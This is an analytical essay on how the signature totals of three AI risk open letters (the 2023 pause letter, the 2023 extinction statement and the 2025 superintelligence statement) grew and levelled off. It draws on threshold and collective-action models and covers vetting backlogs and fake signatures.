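# Signature totals of AI risk open letters: how they grew, levelled off and may have influenced further signing

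## The three statements, and how a visible total could affect the next signer

An open letter on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is a short public text that its organisers post on a website for others to sign. Three of these letters drew wide attention between 2023 and 2025, and their signature totals differed greatly. Organisers often show a running total beside the sign-up form, which visitors can see before deciding whether to sign. The total may encourage some visitors, discourage others, or make no difference. Social scientists have argued about this kind of influence since the 1960s, mostly in relation to strikes, riots and votes, and their models give a fairly exact idea of what to look for in a letter's signature record.

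### The three statements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter) in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Anyone could sign through a form on the letter's web page, which showed 31,810 signatures in 2026.

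The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the extinction statement, titled *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It states in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It makes no demands of any company or government. The page also had a form, but the center filed each name under "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", which left no obvious place for ordinary members of the public. The signatories included the heads of AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

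The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (the superintelligence statement from here on) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, according to its newsletter issue *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Anyone could sign, and by 2026 the total had passed 130,000.

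### What a signature total counts

None of the three lists began at zero. Organisers first approach people privately, and those who agree to sign before the public sees the text are the launch signatories. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. The superintelligence statement opened with hundreds of names, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political commentator Steve Bannon, as Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported in the press release. (The institute's site now dates that release to March 2026, five months after the launch.)

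Sign-up then opens to the public, which lets people add false names. Someone shared the pause letter on social media before its embargo ended, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The Future of Life Institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

Because of such checks, one letter can have several totals. Submitted signatures are all those that people send in, while published signatures are those that pass the organisers' checks and enter the count or the list. Before publishing a signature, the Future of Life Institute runs an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and has a member of its data team review it. It reserves the word "verified" for a smaller group of people who have been in direct contact with it or have publicly declared that they signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement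 Press Release* (2023) set a lower bar, counting a signatory as verified after either email confirmation or personal contact. The two organisations' "verified" figures are therefore not directly comparable.

A total can also combine signatures from more than one site. At one point the superintelligence statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the site of Ekō, a campaign group. A forum user, plex (2025), guessed in *Statement on Superintelligence* that the Ekō route involved less checking and more privacy.

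How staff process signatures affects the shape of a growth curve, regardless of any psychological effect on signers. If staff need a week to clear a backlog, the published total stays flat while submissions keep arriving. If they add a batch from a partner site, the total jumps even if no more people than usual signed that day.

### Granovetter's thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave the best-known account of how one person's decision to join can depend on how many have already joined. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter called people with a threshold of zero, who act even if nobody else does, instigators.

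Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, nobody joins the first rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The replacement raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

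The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold the current share has reached will join next, so

r(t+1) = F[r(t)].

Growth stops at the first share where F(r) = r, because everyone whom that share could persuade has already joined. In the original crowd, two people have thresholds of 0 or 1, so F(1%) is 2% and growth continues. In the altered crowd, F(1%) is 1%, so growth stops there.

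Granovetter also modelled a less artificial crowd, in which thresholds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, at most about six people join. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the final number jumps from about six to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is the same. Granovetter admitted that he had no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, and warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". People may therefore feel nearly as much goodwill toward a letter that stops at a few hundred names as toward one that reaches many thousands.

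The simple version of the model rests on the assumption that each person reacts to what everyone else has done. This assumption fits a sign-up page better than a riot, because every visitor to the page can read the same total, while a rioter on one street cannot see the next. But the simple version also counts everyone equally, which fits a sign-up page less well than a riot because some names carry more weight than others. Granovetter dealt with unequal influence by counting friends twice. For example, a person with a threshold of 50 per cent who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. If 20 of the crowd are friends and 15 of those friends have joined, the weighted share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. Similarly, Hinton's name may influence a computer scientist reading a letter as much as the names of a great many strangers.

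The model also gives organisers a reason to recruit launch signatories. Suppose one outsider joins the riot in the altered crowd, where it had stopped at a single rioter. Two people are now rioting, so both people with threshold 2 join, and the riot spreads to everyone. Similarly, a list that opens with several hundred names can't be stopped by a gap in the thresholds below that number, though a gap higher up can still stop it.

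Writers on collective action use "critical mass" to mean the size at which a movement can sustain itself. *Social information and political participation on the internet* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2011) reviews this work and describes two versions of the idea. The sociologists Marwell and Oliver held that a cause needs enough people with the interest and resources to achieve its aim, and that the number of other sympathisers hardly matters. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose version is closer to Granovetter's, supposed that most people's thresholds cluster around the middle, at about 45 per cent, so that numbers grow slowly, rise sharply once they near that level, and then flatten, forming an S-shaped curve. A supporter of the letters also used the term in a reply to plex's post about the superintelligence statement, urging readers to "mobilise a critical mass" of the public majority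 that opposed unchecked development.

### How a total could raise or lower signing

Thresholds describe how people respond to a number but don't explain why they care about it. One possible reason is that a large total is evidence that the cause is viable, and few people want to spend even a minute on a petition that will fail unnoticed. Margetts and colleagues treat this as a central effect of what they call social information, which is information about what others are doing or have done. In their account, real-time figures change how likely a campaign seems to succeed, and therefore the benefit of joining it.

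People also face less risk when they act as part of a larger group. A rioter in a large crowd is less likely to be arrested, and Granovetter expected that teachers without tenure would wait for more colleagues to strike before joining in than tenured teachers would. An academic or laboratory employee who fears looking foolish or disloyal may likewise wait for others to sign a statement on AI. The Center for AI Safety had such people in mind when it noted that some find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted its statement to create common knowledge, meaning that people know experts are worried and know that everybody else knows it too. The Future of Life Institute adopted the same aim for the superintelligence statement.

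A visible total could also influence people through conformity. People give more readily to charity when they learn that others have given, and some people adopt whatever looks like the majority view. Evidence for the second tendency, the bandwagon effect, is limited. Margetts and colleagues point out that where researchers have found it, it seems to follow news of rising support rather than of a fixed level. A total on a page shows only a level, so readers see a trend only if they come back later or hear announcements that the number has grown. The Future of Life Institute made such announcements and plainly expected them to help. Its newsletter reported more than 65,000 signatures and then immediately asked, "Will you join us?" The institute's *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, a kit of ready-made social media posts, invites people to join "thousands of individuals".

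A large total could also discourage signing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups should find it hard to act together. His reasoning, as Centola (2013) summarizes it, is that the more people a collective good requires, the less any single contribution is worth. A visitor who reads that 30,000 people have signed may reasonably conclude that one more name adds nothing.

The political scientist Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, worked through a small game that makes the point exact. Ten people would each gain one unit if at least three of them act. Each knows only her own cost of acting, which may lie anywhere between zero and one. It pays her to act if that cost is smaller than the chance that her action decides the matter, which is the chance that exactly two of the other nine act. If everybody acts whenever their cost falls below some cut-off c,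 the cut-off has to satisfy

36c²(1 − c)⁷ = c.

There are three solutions. In the first, c is zero and nobody acts, because nobody expects anyone else to. In the second, each person acts with a probability of about 3.6 per cent. In the third, that probability is about 28 per cent, which makes the chance of reaching three a little better than even. The same people with the same interests can arrive at any of these solutions, depending on what they expect of each other.

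Lohmann's players choose without seeing what the others do. If they could see a running total, and the goal were three, the person arriving at a total of two would know that acting would meet the goal, and so would have a strong reason to act. Anyone arriving after that would know that further effort was wasted. So a total can encourage people up to a target and discourage them after it. It is doubtful how far this applies to the AI letters, since none of the three names a number of signatures at which anything happens, though a visitor can still have their own idea of how many is enough. Where there is an official target, its level should matter. Ginzburg (2019), in *Slacktivism*, modelled online petitions that take little effort to sign and found that, with very many citizens, participation rises with the required quota.

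It is hard to see how the chance of tipping the result could motivate the thirty-thousandth signer. Lohmann conceded that turnouts in the thousands or millions are the real challenge for this kind of theory. People who sign in such large numbers probably do so for other reasons, such as wanting to put their view on record, so the argument that one name adds nothing is less likely to deter them.

A small total can also discourage people from signing. A visitor who thought the cause was popular and then finds only 212 names has reason to think it less likely to succeed and signing less safe.

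Theory alone doesn't settle whether a higher visible total encourages or discourages the next signer, and street protest offers examples of both effects. *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* describes two field experiments in Germany in which supporters of a left-leaning movement became more willing to march as their own side's expected turnout grew, while supporters of a right-leaning movement became less willing.

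### Four reasons why a total levels off

Nearly every total eventually reaches a plateau, where few new signatures arrive. This can happen for at least four reasons. Almost everyone who would sign and can hear about the letter may already have signed. Attention may fade, so that willing people no longer come across the letter. The threshold process may stall at a gap, with many people waiting for a larger total than the one they see. Or people may look at the total and decide that enough have signed. If attention has faded, fresh publicity can still raise the total. In the other three cases, the total has reached a ceiling, a limit that more time and more publicity of the same kind would not lift. A change in the number on the page could still lift the ceiling if people are waiting for a larger total or think that enough have signed, but not if the willing audience has already signed.

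Suppose a statement gains 1,000 signatures on its first day, 500 on the second, 250 on the third, and so on towards 2,000. Any of the four causes can produce exactly this record:

- The willing audience numbers 2,000, and each day half of those who have not yet signed do so.
- The page draws 10,000 visitors on the first day, 5,000 on the second and 2,500 on the third, and one visitor in ten signs throughout.
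- A thousand people will sign whatever the total is. Beyond them, one person is waiting for a total of 2, one for 4, one for 6, and so on. If people respond each day to the previous day's figure, the total goes from 1,000 to 1,500 to 1,750 and comes to rest at 2,000, where F(r) = r.
- The page draws a steady 10,000 visitors a day, but they grow less inclined to sign as the total climbs. One in ten signs when it stands at zero, one in twenty when it stands at 1,000, and nobody once it reaches 2,000.

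Curve-fitting cannot separate these cases, because the signature data are the same in each. The number of new signatures on a given day is the number of visitors multiplied by the share who sign, and the curve records only the product. A count of visits would show whether attention had fallen, but finding out why people who still visited had stopped signing requires an experiment.

| Cause of the plateau | New publicity among the same public | The page shows a larger number | The page shows no number |
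|---|---|---|---|
| Willing audience used up | Visitors come, few sign | No change | No change |
| Attention has faded | Signing resumes at the old rate | No change | No change |
| Threshold process has stalled | Visitors come, few sign | Signing resumes | No gain |
| People think enough have signed | Visitors come, few sign | No gain | Signing resumes |

In the example's threshold case, if an organiser added 1,000 names from a partner site, the displayed total would rise to 3,000 and another 1,000 people would eventually sign on their own. In the other three cases, nobody would follow. The 5,000 signatures from Ekō were an addition of this kind, but they could serve as a test only if the date they entered the total were known and nothing else, such as a burst of news coverage, had happened around then. The publicity test is also limited, because a campaign in a new language or country reaches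 people outside the original audience. A surge after such a campaign therefore does not prove that the original audience still included people willing to sign.

Real letters probably level off for several of these reasons at once, in a mix that changes from week to week. In the large-population model in Battaglini and Palfrey's *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (2024), success comes either at once or never. If signatures behave at all like that, a letter whose total has been flat for months is unlikely to be building towards later success.

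### What an outside observer can learn from a total

Politicians and journalists also read the signature total, and how they interpret it affects whether signing is worthwhile. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, modelled a political leader who does not know how bad a policy is and takes a cue from how many people protest against it. Some protesters are extremists, who turn out regardless of what they privately know because they want to push the leader their way. Some moderates are nearly indifferent and stay at home. Only the activist moderates decide whether to protest based on what they know. The leader therefore discounts the turnout to allow for extremists, and changes policy if the estimated number of activist moderates is above a critical level.

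The turnout therefore matters in comparison with what the leader expected. If 30,000 people would sign any letter against a large technology company, the leader learns nothing from a total of 30,000. The same total is much more informative if the leader had expected 5,000. For the same reason, a few unexpected names can matter more than thousands of predictable ones.

In *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, the economists Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019) treat petitions and protests as informal elections. No rule fixes what a given count will bring about, so the outcome depends on what the audience infers from it. Each citizen has a private hint about the true state of affairs. Citizens also differ in how burdensome they find taking part, and some enjoy it. Those who find it least burdensome take part whatever their hint, and those who find it most burdensome never do. People in between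 take part only if their hint is alarming, so only their decisions add information. The total also includes an unpredictable number of activists, who count as noise in the model.

An invented example shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose 60 per cent of citizens receive an alarming hint if the danger is real and 40 per cent if it is not, and one citizen in twenty belongs to the middle group. Turnout will then differ between the two cases by a fifth of 5 per cent, or 1 per cent of the population. If the number of activists can easily vary by 2 per cent either way, the observer can hardly tell whether the danger is real.

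Signing an online letter takes a minute and carries no risk for most people, so a large open total will contain many names that would have been there regardless. An employee of an AI company may lose goodwill at work by signing, which makes that person's name better evidence. Ekmekci and Lauermann conclude that even when participation is no burden, turnout can still inform a policy maker whose leanings are close to those of the citizens, provided that the citizens are well enough informed. When the policy maker leans further away, some burden helps because it makes the participants more credible.

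Their model also describes how the observer's response to the total affects the next person's incentive to sign. The policy maker changes course if turnout passes a tipping point, so a person's effort is worthwhile to the extent that the total is likely to land at that point. While noise obscures the informative participants, each additional one makes a total at the tipping point more likely and so encourages others to join, which is positive feedback. Once turnout is a clear signal, an additional participant makes such a total less likely, and the incentive to join weakens.

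Lohmann (1994) saw a decline of this sort in Leipzig, where East Germans held forty-two Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. The early marches undermined the regime by revealing to the public how malign it was. Later marches revealed less and less, and they slowly died out. New signatures on an open letter could dwindle in the same way, even with plenty of sympathisers yet to sign, because everyone who was going to act on the news that so many people were worried had already heard it.

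## The pause letter of March 2023: from about 1,100 names to more than 30,000

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most people first heard of it when the press reported it on 29 March. By then it had more than a thousand signatures. Later totals conflict. Sources from the same few days give 1,800 and 30,000 signatures, and a paper written that May gives 50,000. Most of the differences would be explained if some sources counted published signatures and others counted submitted ones. In that case, most early signers probably never saw an up-to-date total.

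### The first counts

The Future of Life Institute spent weeks approaching people privately before it published the letter. It obtained signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures this way, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signers by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The first public counts therefore include a large share of people who signed before the launch, and are a poor measure of how the public responded.

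*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune early on 29 March, gave a figure of 1,100 signatures. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) reported more than 1,000 the same day. Two other figures have no exact date but fit into the days that followed. *Experts call for a pause on out of control AI race*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, gave over 1,300, and the World Economic Forum (2023) gave more than 1,400. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 by Friday 31 March. DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* gave more than 2,000 "as of Saturday", apparently 1 April.

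These figures are all rounded down, so the daily rates are approximate. The total rose by about 350 a day between 29 and 31 March, and by about 200 the next day. If each day's gain had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the letter would have levelled off at about 2,300 names. That projection is far below the 30,000 the letter passed because the institute was holding back new names during those days.

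### False names and the suspended list

At first, names entered in the form went onto the list before anyone had checked who sent them, and staff deleted false ones as they noticed them. This arrangement quickly broke down when the letter leaked before its press embargo ended.

Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the embargo ended, and that the rapper Ja Rule was also among the top names. Altman's name was especially surprising because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop training its next model. Anthony Aguirre, then the institute's vice-president, told Pirate Wires that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them. On 29 March, Hendrix still found an entry for "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist", a film character played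 by Keanu Reeves.

Someone also added the names of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which drew on British coverage from 1 April. The institute deleted his name, but only after he had learned of it and the story had spread.

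An organiser of an earlier online petition recommended checking names before publishing them. In that campaign, a person read each name before it appeared, and new names went up in batches every hour or two. The institute soon took a similar approach, posting a notice above the list that it was still collecting signatures but "pausing their appearance on the letter" until its vetting caught up. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the institute now had a process for verifying every new signatory.

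The change of method also changed what the count measured. On 29 March it included everyone who had filled in the form, except for the false names that staff had caught. A few days later it included only names that staff had cleared. The earliest counts are therefore slightly higher than the number of people who had really signed, and the counts just after the change are probably much lower. Joining them into one curve makes signing appear to slow down just as the backlog was growing.

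The false names may also have encouraged some real people to sign and discouraged others. Altman's name, which was listed only briefly, could have reassured an AI company employee who was nervous about signing. Xi's name, or John Wick's, gave visitors a reason to distrust the whole list. Nobody measured either effect, and neither depends on the total number of signatures.

### Reconciling 1,800, 30,000 and 50,000

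On the Friday that Reuters counted 1,800 signatures, the institute claimed more than sixteen times as many. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, whose page is dated 31 March, invited readers to join Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and "over 30,000 other concerned individuals". Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also gave more than 30,000. That article must have appeared at about the same time, because PC Gamer cited it when covering the criticism in the Reuters story.

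The simplest explanation is that the larger figure counted submitted signatures, which only the institute's staff could see. Alternatively, someone may have edited the newsletter's page later. The institute's page dates are unreliable. The following issue of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Jones, 2023) is also dated 31 March, yet it mentions a policy paper that the institute published on 12 April. But a wrong date on the newsletter would not explain why the same number appeared in Vice.

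The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), also dated 31 March, lists over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors among the signatories. Together these groups come to more than 3,300 people, far above the total reported in the press that day. The institute says it will keep updating the page, so it may have added these figures later. Or it may have counted submissions, in which case chief executives and professors made up about 11 per cent of 30,000. Signers presumably supplied their own job titles, as whoever signed as John Wick did.

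The highest figure comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote that the letter had gained over 50,000 signatures in fewer than two months, which dates the figure to about mid-May 2023. Four months later, when the proposed six-month pause would have ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gave only "more than 30,000" signatories. The Guardian (2023) used the same figure that day, 21 September. An organisation with 50,000 published names would hardly have described them as more than 30,000, so the May figure was probably also a count of submissions.

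If so, at least a third of the submissions never entered the published count. Duplicates, unconfirmed email addresses and false names could all have contributed. But Struckman and Kupiec do not explain where they found the figure. They may have read it on the letter's page, in which case visitors that May would have seen a much higher total than the one the institute later stood by.

The total has also fallen, from 33,705 on 23 February 2026 to 31,810 on 3 August 2026, a drop of 1,895 names, or nearly 6 per cent. The earlier figure comes from a copy of the Future of Life Institute's letter page saved by a third-party wiki, and the later one from the page itself. The page invites people to write in if the institute has listed them by mistake, but it seems unlikely that so many did so within six months, three years after the launch. The institute, which has not published a reason, more likely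 removed a batch of entries or changed how it counts.

| Date | Signatures | Source | What the figure probably counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,000 | Hendrix | Names on the list, some of them false |
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Kahn | Names on the list, some of them false |
| Late March 2023 | over 1,300 | IET | Names on the list |
| Late March 2023 | more than 1,400 | World Economic Forum | Names on the list |
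| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters | Published signatures |
| 31 March 2023 (page date) | over 30,000 | Akhil | Submitted signatures |
| About 31 March 2023 | more than 30,000 | Vice | Submitted signatures |
| 1 April 2023 | about 1,800 | Asia Business Daily | Published signatures |
| 1 April 2023 (apparently) | more than 2,000 | DP Tribune | Published signatures |
| Mid-May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec | Submitted signatures |
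| 21 September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute, The Guardian | Published signatures |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Future of Life Institute (saved copy) | Published signatures |
| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute | Published signatures |

The published total rose from about 2,000 to more than 30,000 between April and September 2023. It may have climbed steadily or jumped as staff cleared the backlog in batches.

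### What people saw when they signed

If 30,000 people had signed by 1 April while the page showed 2,000, more than nine in ten of them would have signed without seeing a total near the real one.

If people have thresholds of the kind Granovetter described, a backlog makes them respond to the number of published signatures rather than the number of people who have signed. Someone who will sign only after 5,000 others sees 2,000 on the page and leaves, although 30,000 people have signed. While the displayed number stays at 2,000, it can bring in only people with thresholds of 2,000 or less. Anyone who signed during that time must have had a low threshold or responded to something else, such as the text, a friend's message or the news.

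A large total on the page therefore cannot have prompted most of the first 30,000 signatures. It could have prompted some later ones, once the page showed a five-figure number. A current total might also have brought in more people. If many potential signers were waiting to see 5,000 or 10,000 names, the backlog kept them away.

This argument assumes that the counter stopped when the list did, which is likely but not certain. The institute's notice was about names appearing on the list. If the counter kept including new submissions, Vice may have taken its figure of 30,000 from it, while other journalists counted the names below. But the press figures rose slowly, from 1,800 on Friday to 2,000 on Saturday, which suggests that staff were adding to a published number by hand.

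People could also see a total in places other than the page. The institute claimed that its newsletter had more than 25,000 subscribers. If the newsletter went out on the date it bears, a subscriber could read that 30,000 people had signed and then follow the link to a page showing about 2,000. Readers of Fortune had seen 1,100. If the institute recorded when people signed and which link they followed, it could, in principle, compare how readily these groups signed. The comparison would still be imperfect, since newsletter subscribers are more likely to agree with the institute in the first place.

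The submission figures also suggest that interest faded quickly. If the letter had 30,000 submissions by 31 March, they arrived at roughly 10,000 a day once the news broke. If another 20,000 arrived by the middle of May, the rate fell to about 400 a day. Growth in UK government petitions also typically slows this sharply within days. Between September 2023 and February 2026, the letter's published total grew by no more than about 3,700, or four a day.

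Fading attention is the most likely cause of the early slowdown, because news coverage was heaviest in the first days. The letter also became outdated. It asked for a six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the institute wrote in September 2023 that the letter was expiring. The form was still open in August 2026, but AI companies had long since released much stronger models, so visitors had little reason to sign, whatever total the counter showed. The small number of late signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many people a newer appeal could reach, even though the final total is close to that of the institute's 2015 letter on autonomous weapons.

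The letter's wording probably also limited how many people were willing to sign. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on the White House's plan for AI rights, told Hendrix that a collective pause would be a good idea. But he wanted a plan for what would follow the pause and an acknowledgement of the harm existing systems already caused, and he found neither in the letter. More signatures would not have resolved objections like his.

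### Why early signers put their names to it

For a course at MIT in spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked some of the first signers why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find publicly, and added nearly every early signatory connected with MIT in the hope of more replies. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent. They spoke to 21 people and collected the other answers through two online forms. The respondents came from five continents and included professors of computer science and law, retired academics and company heads. Struckman and Kupiec admit that the sample was very small and biased, and it leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

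Hardly any of the respondents had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several did not agree with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said that the letter's sentiment matched his own on average.

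They signed because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted other people to take notice. Some wanted to reach developers. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Others wanted regulators to act sooner. Many, including Joe Kwon, hoped to reach the general public. Kwon would have been happy with more attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

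The organisers had similar expectations. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, wrote in its September release that he had wanted to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded. He cited surveys, rather than the signature total, as evidence that the public was very concerned.

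A few respondents did mention other signers. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, came closest to discussing the total. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference", he said, adding that regulators would. The software researcher James Koppel saw the letter as an attempt to bring as many people as possible together on common ground, which implies that numbers mattered to him as an aim of the letter, though not as his reason for signing. Two others seem to have cared more about who had signed than how many. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw that it could have an impact "given the main signatories". Vardi valued it as the first public statement of its kind from many technology leaders.

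None of the quoted signers gives the running total as a reason for signing, but this is only weak evidence that the total had no effect. The study's longer form had twenty questions, such as how people had heard of the letter and whether they thought a moratorium was necessary, but none concerned the number of signatures. Many of these people had also signed at the institute's personal request, before the public could see any total, so they resemble Granovetter's instigators. The study did not include the later signers, whose decisions a total could have influenced.

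The interviews are more useful for judging what the total meant. Among the early experts, at least, a signature often meant only that the signer was worried and wanted the worry to be heard, so 30,000 signatures were not necessarily 30,000 votes for a six-month pause. Someone who signs to express worry can think one more name is useful even if the pause is unachievable, so a large total need not deter them.

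### Names and numbers in the news

Many people must have first learned of the letter from news stories, which gave a few famous names and the number of signatures, usually in that order. Kahn's headline put Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak "among over 1,100" signers. Of ten headlines from about the first week of coverage, including those of Reuters, Vice and Hendrix, Kahn's is the only one that gives the number of signatures, while four mention Musk. Ten headlines are far too few for a firm conclusion about the press as a whole.

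In the articles themselves, the count usually introduces a list of names. The World Economic Forum reported more than 1,400 signers, then immediately named Wozniak, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. IET did the same with its figure of 1,300, though it mistakenly placed Bengio and Russell at DeepMind. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) listed names under the heading "Who signed it?" and attributed the list of "confirmed signatories" to the institute.

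Struckman and Kupiec believe that the experts' signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, attributed both the attention and the pushback to the letter's dire tone and high-profile signatories. Neither tested the explanation, but it fits the order of events. The letter was already major news when its published total was just over a thousand, and BBC Radio 4 led its six o'clock news with it. That total was modest for an online petition, so its size can't explain the coverage.

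Musk's name also drew criticism. Reuters called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign" in its headline and reported that his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Tegmark responded to the suspicion that Musk was trying to slow down the competition by saying that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter cited, thought it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed, given reports that misinformation on Twitter had increased since he bought it.

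Granovetter's weighted model could describe this letter only if some signers had negative weights for certain readers. Musk's name could make a visitor who admired him more likely to sign and one who distrusted him less likely, even though both saw the same list and total.

The institute relied less on the number over time. Its first newsletter after the launch used the figure "over 30,000" in its appeal for signatures. The next one, by Jones, listed the letter's effects without giving a signature count. It reported that twelve members of the European Parliament had called for rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and that a US Senate subcommittee had discussed the letter at a hearing. When the institute cited the total again in September, it described the signers as "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders", although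 the form was open to anyone.

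## The extinction statement of May 2023: a selected list of names

Anyone could sign the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute set out to publish every genuine name. Two months later the Center for AI Safety also put a form on its page, but it published only the names its staff thought notable enough, and it showed no running total. The list held 376 names the day after release and 689 in October 2024. Neither number is a good guide to how many people wanted to sign, because the center has apparently not said how many names it left out.

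### From 376 names to 689

On 30 May 2023, the day of release, Fortune (2023) described Sam Altman as one of over 300 signatories, while Roose (2023) reported more than 350 in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Both figures are rounded down, so they don't conflict. The center's press release gave no number, so the reporters presumably counted the names or asked.

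The Center for AI Safety's page listed 376 people on the afternoon of 31 May, according to a mirror of an archived copy. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published a week after the statement's release, gave the total only as "hundreds" of signers, from more than two dozen countries. The latest complete copy of the list, from 4 October 2024, has 689 names, a net gain of 313 in sixteen months, or fewer than one a day. At least one earlier signer, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a member of the House of Lords, was no longer listed by then.

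| Date | Names | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2023 | over 300 | Fortune |
| 30 May 2023 | more than 350 | Roose |
| 31 May 2023 | 376 | Center for AI Safety (archived copy) |
| Early June 2023 | "hundreds" | Center for AI Safety (newsletter) |
| 4 October 2024 | 689 | Center for AI Safety (saved copy) |

A January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page shows only the first 50 names, probably because the rest load on request. The top 49 are the same as in October 2024, in the same order. Staff had added ten of those 49 after May 2023, including Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. By January 2026, the center had apparently stopped adding people to the most prominent part of the list, though it may have kept adding them lower down.

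None of these copies shows a running total. The page could have shown one between these copies, but nothing suggests that it did. Visitors who wanted the number had to count the names or read the news. People also passed the statement on without a figure. Loosley (2023), in *Hundreds sign statement "AI is a doomsday extinction-level risk"*, sent an Australian mailing list the text and the first fourteen names, from Geoffrey Hinton to Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and then wrote "Continued".

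### From the form to the list

The Center for AI Safety's form asked signers for their full name, work email address, title and affiliation, and had a box for AI scientists to tick. Signers then had to click a link that the center sent to their work address. Anyone who clicked too late had to try again, which the center described as part of "maintaining signatory integrity". The center also warned signers that it might contact them to verify their identity.

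The center built the email check before the launch, so it avoided the open list that had let false names onto the pause letter. But a person helping the organisers said on a forum that some submissions came from confirmed addresses that might still not belong to the person named, and that staff had to look into these separately.

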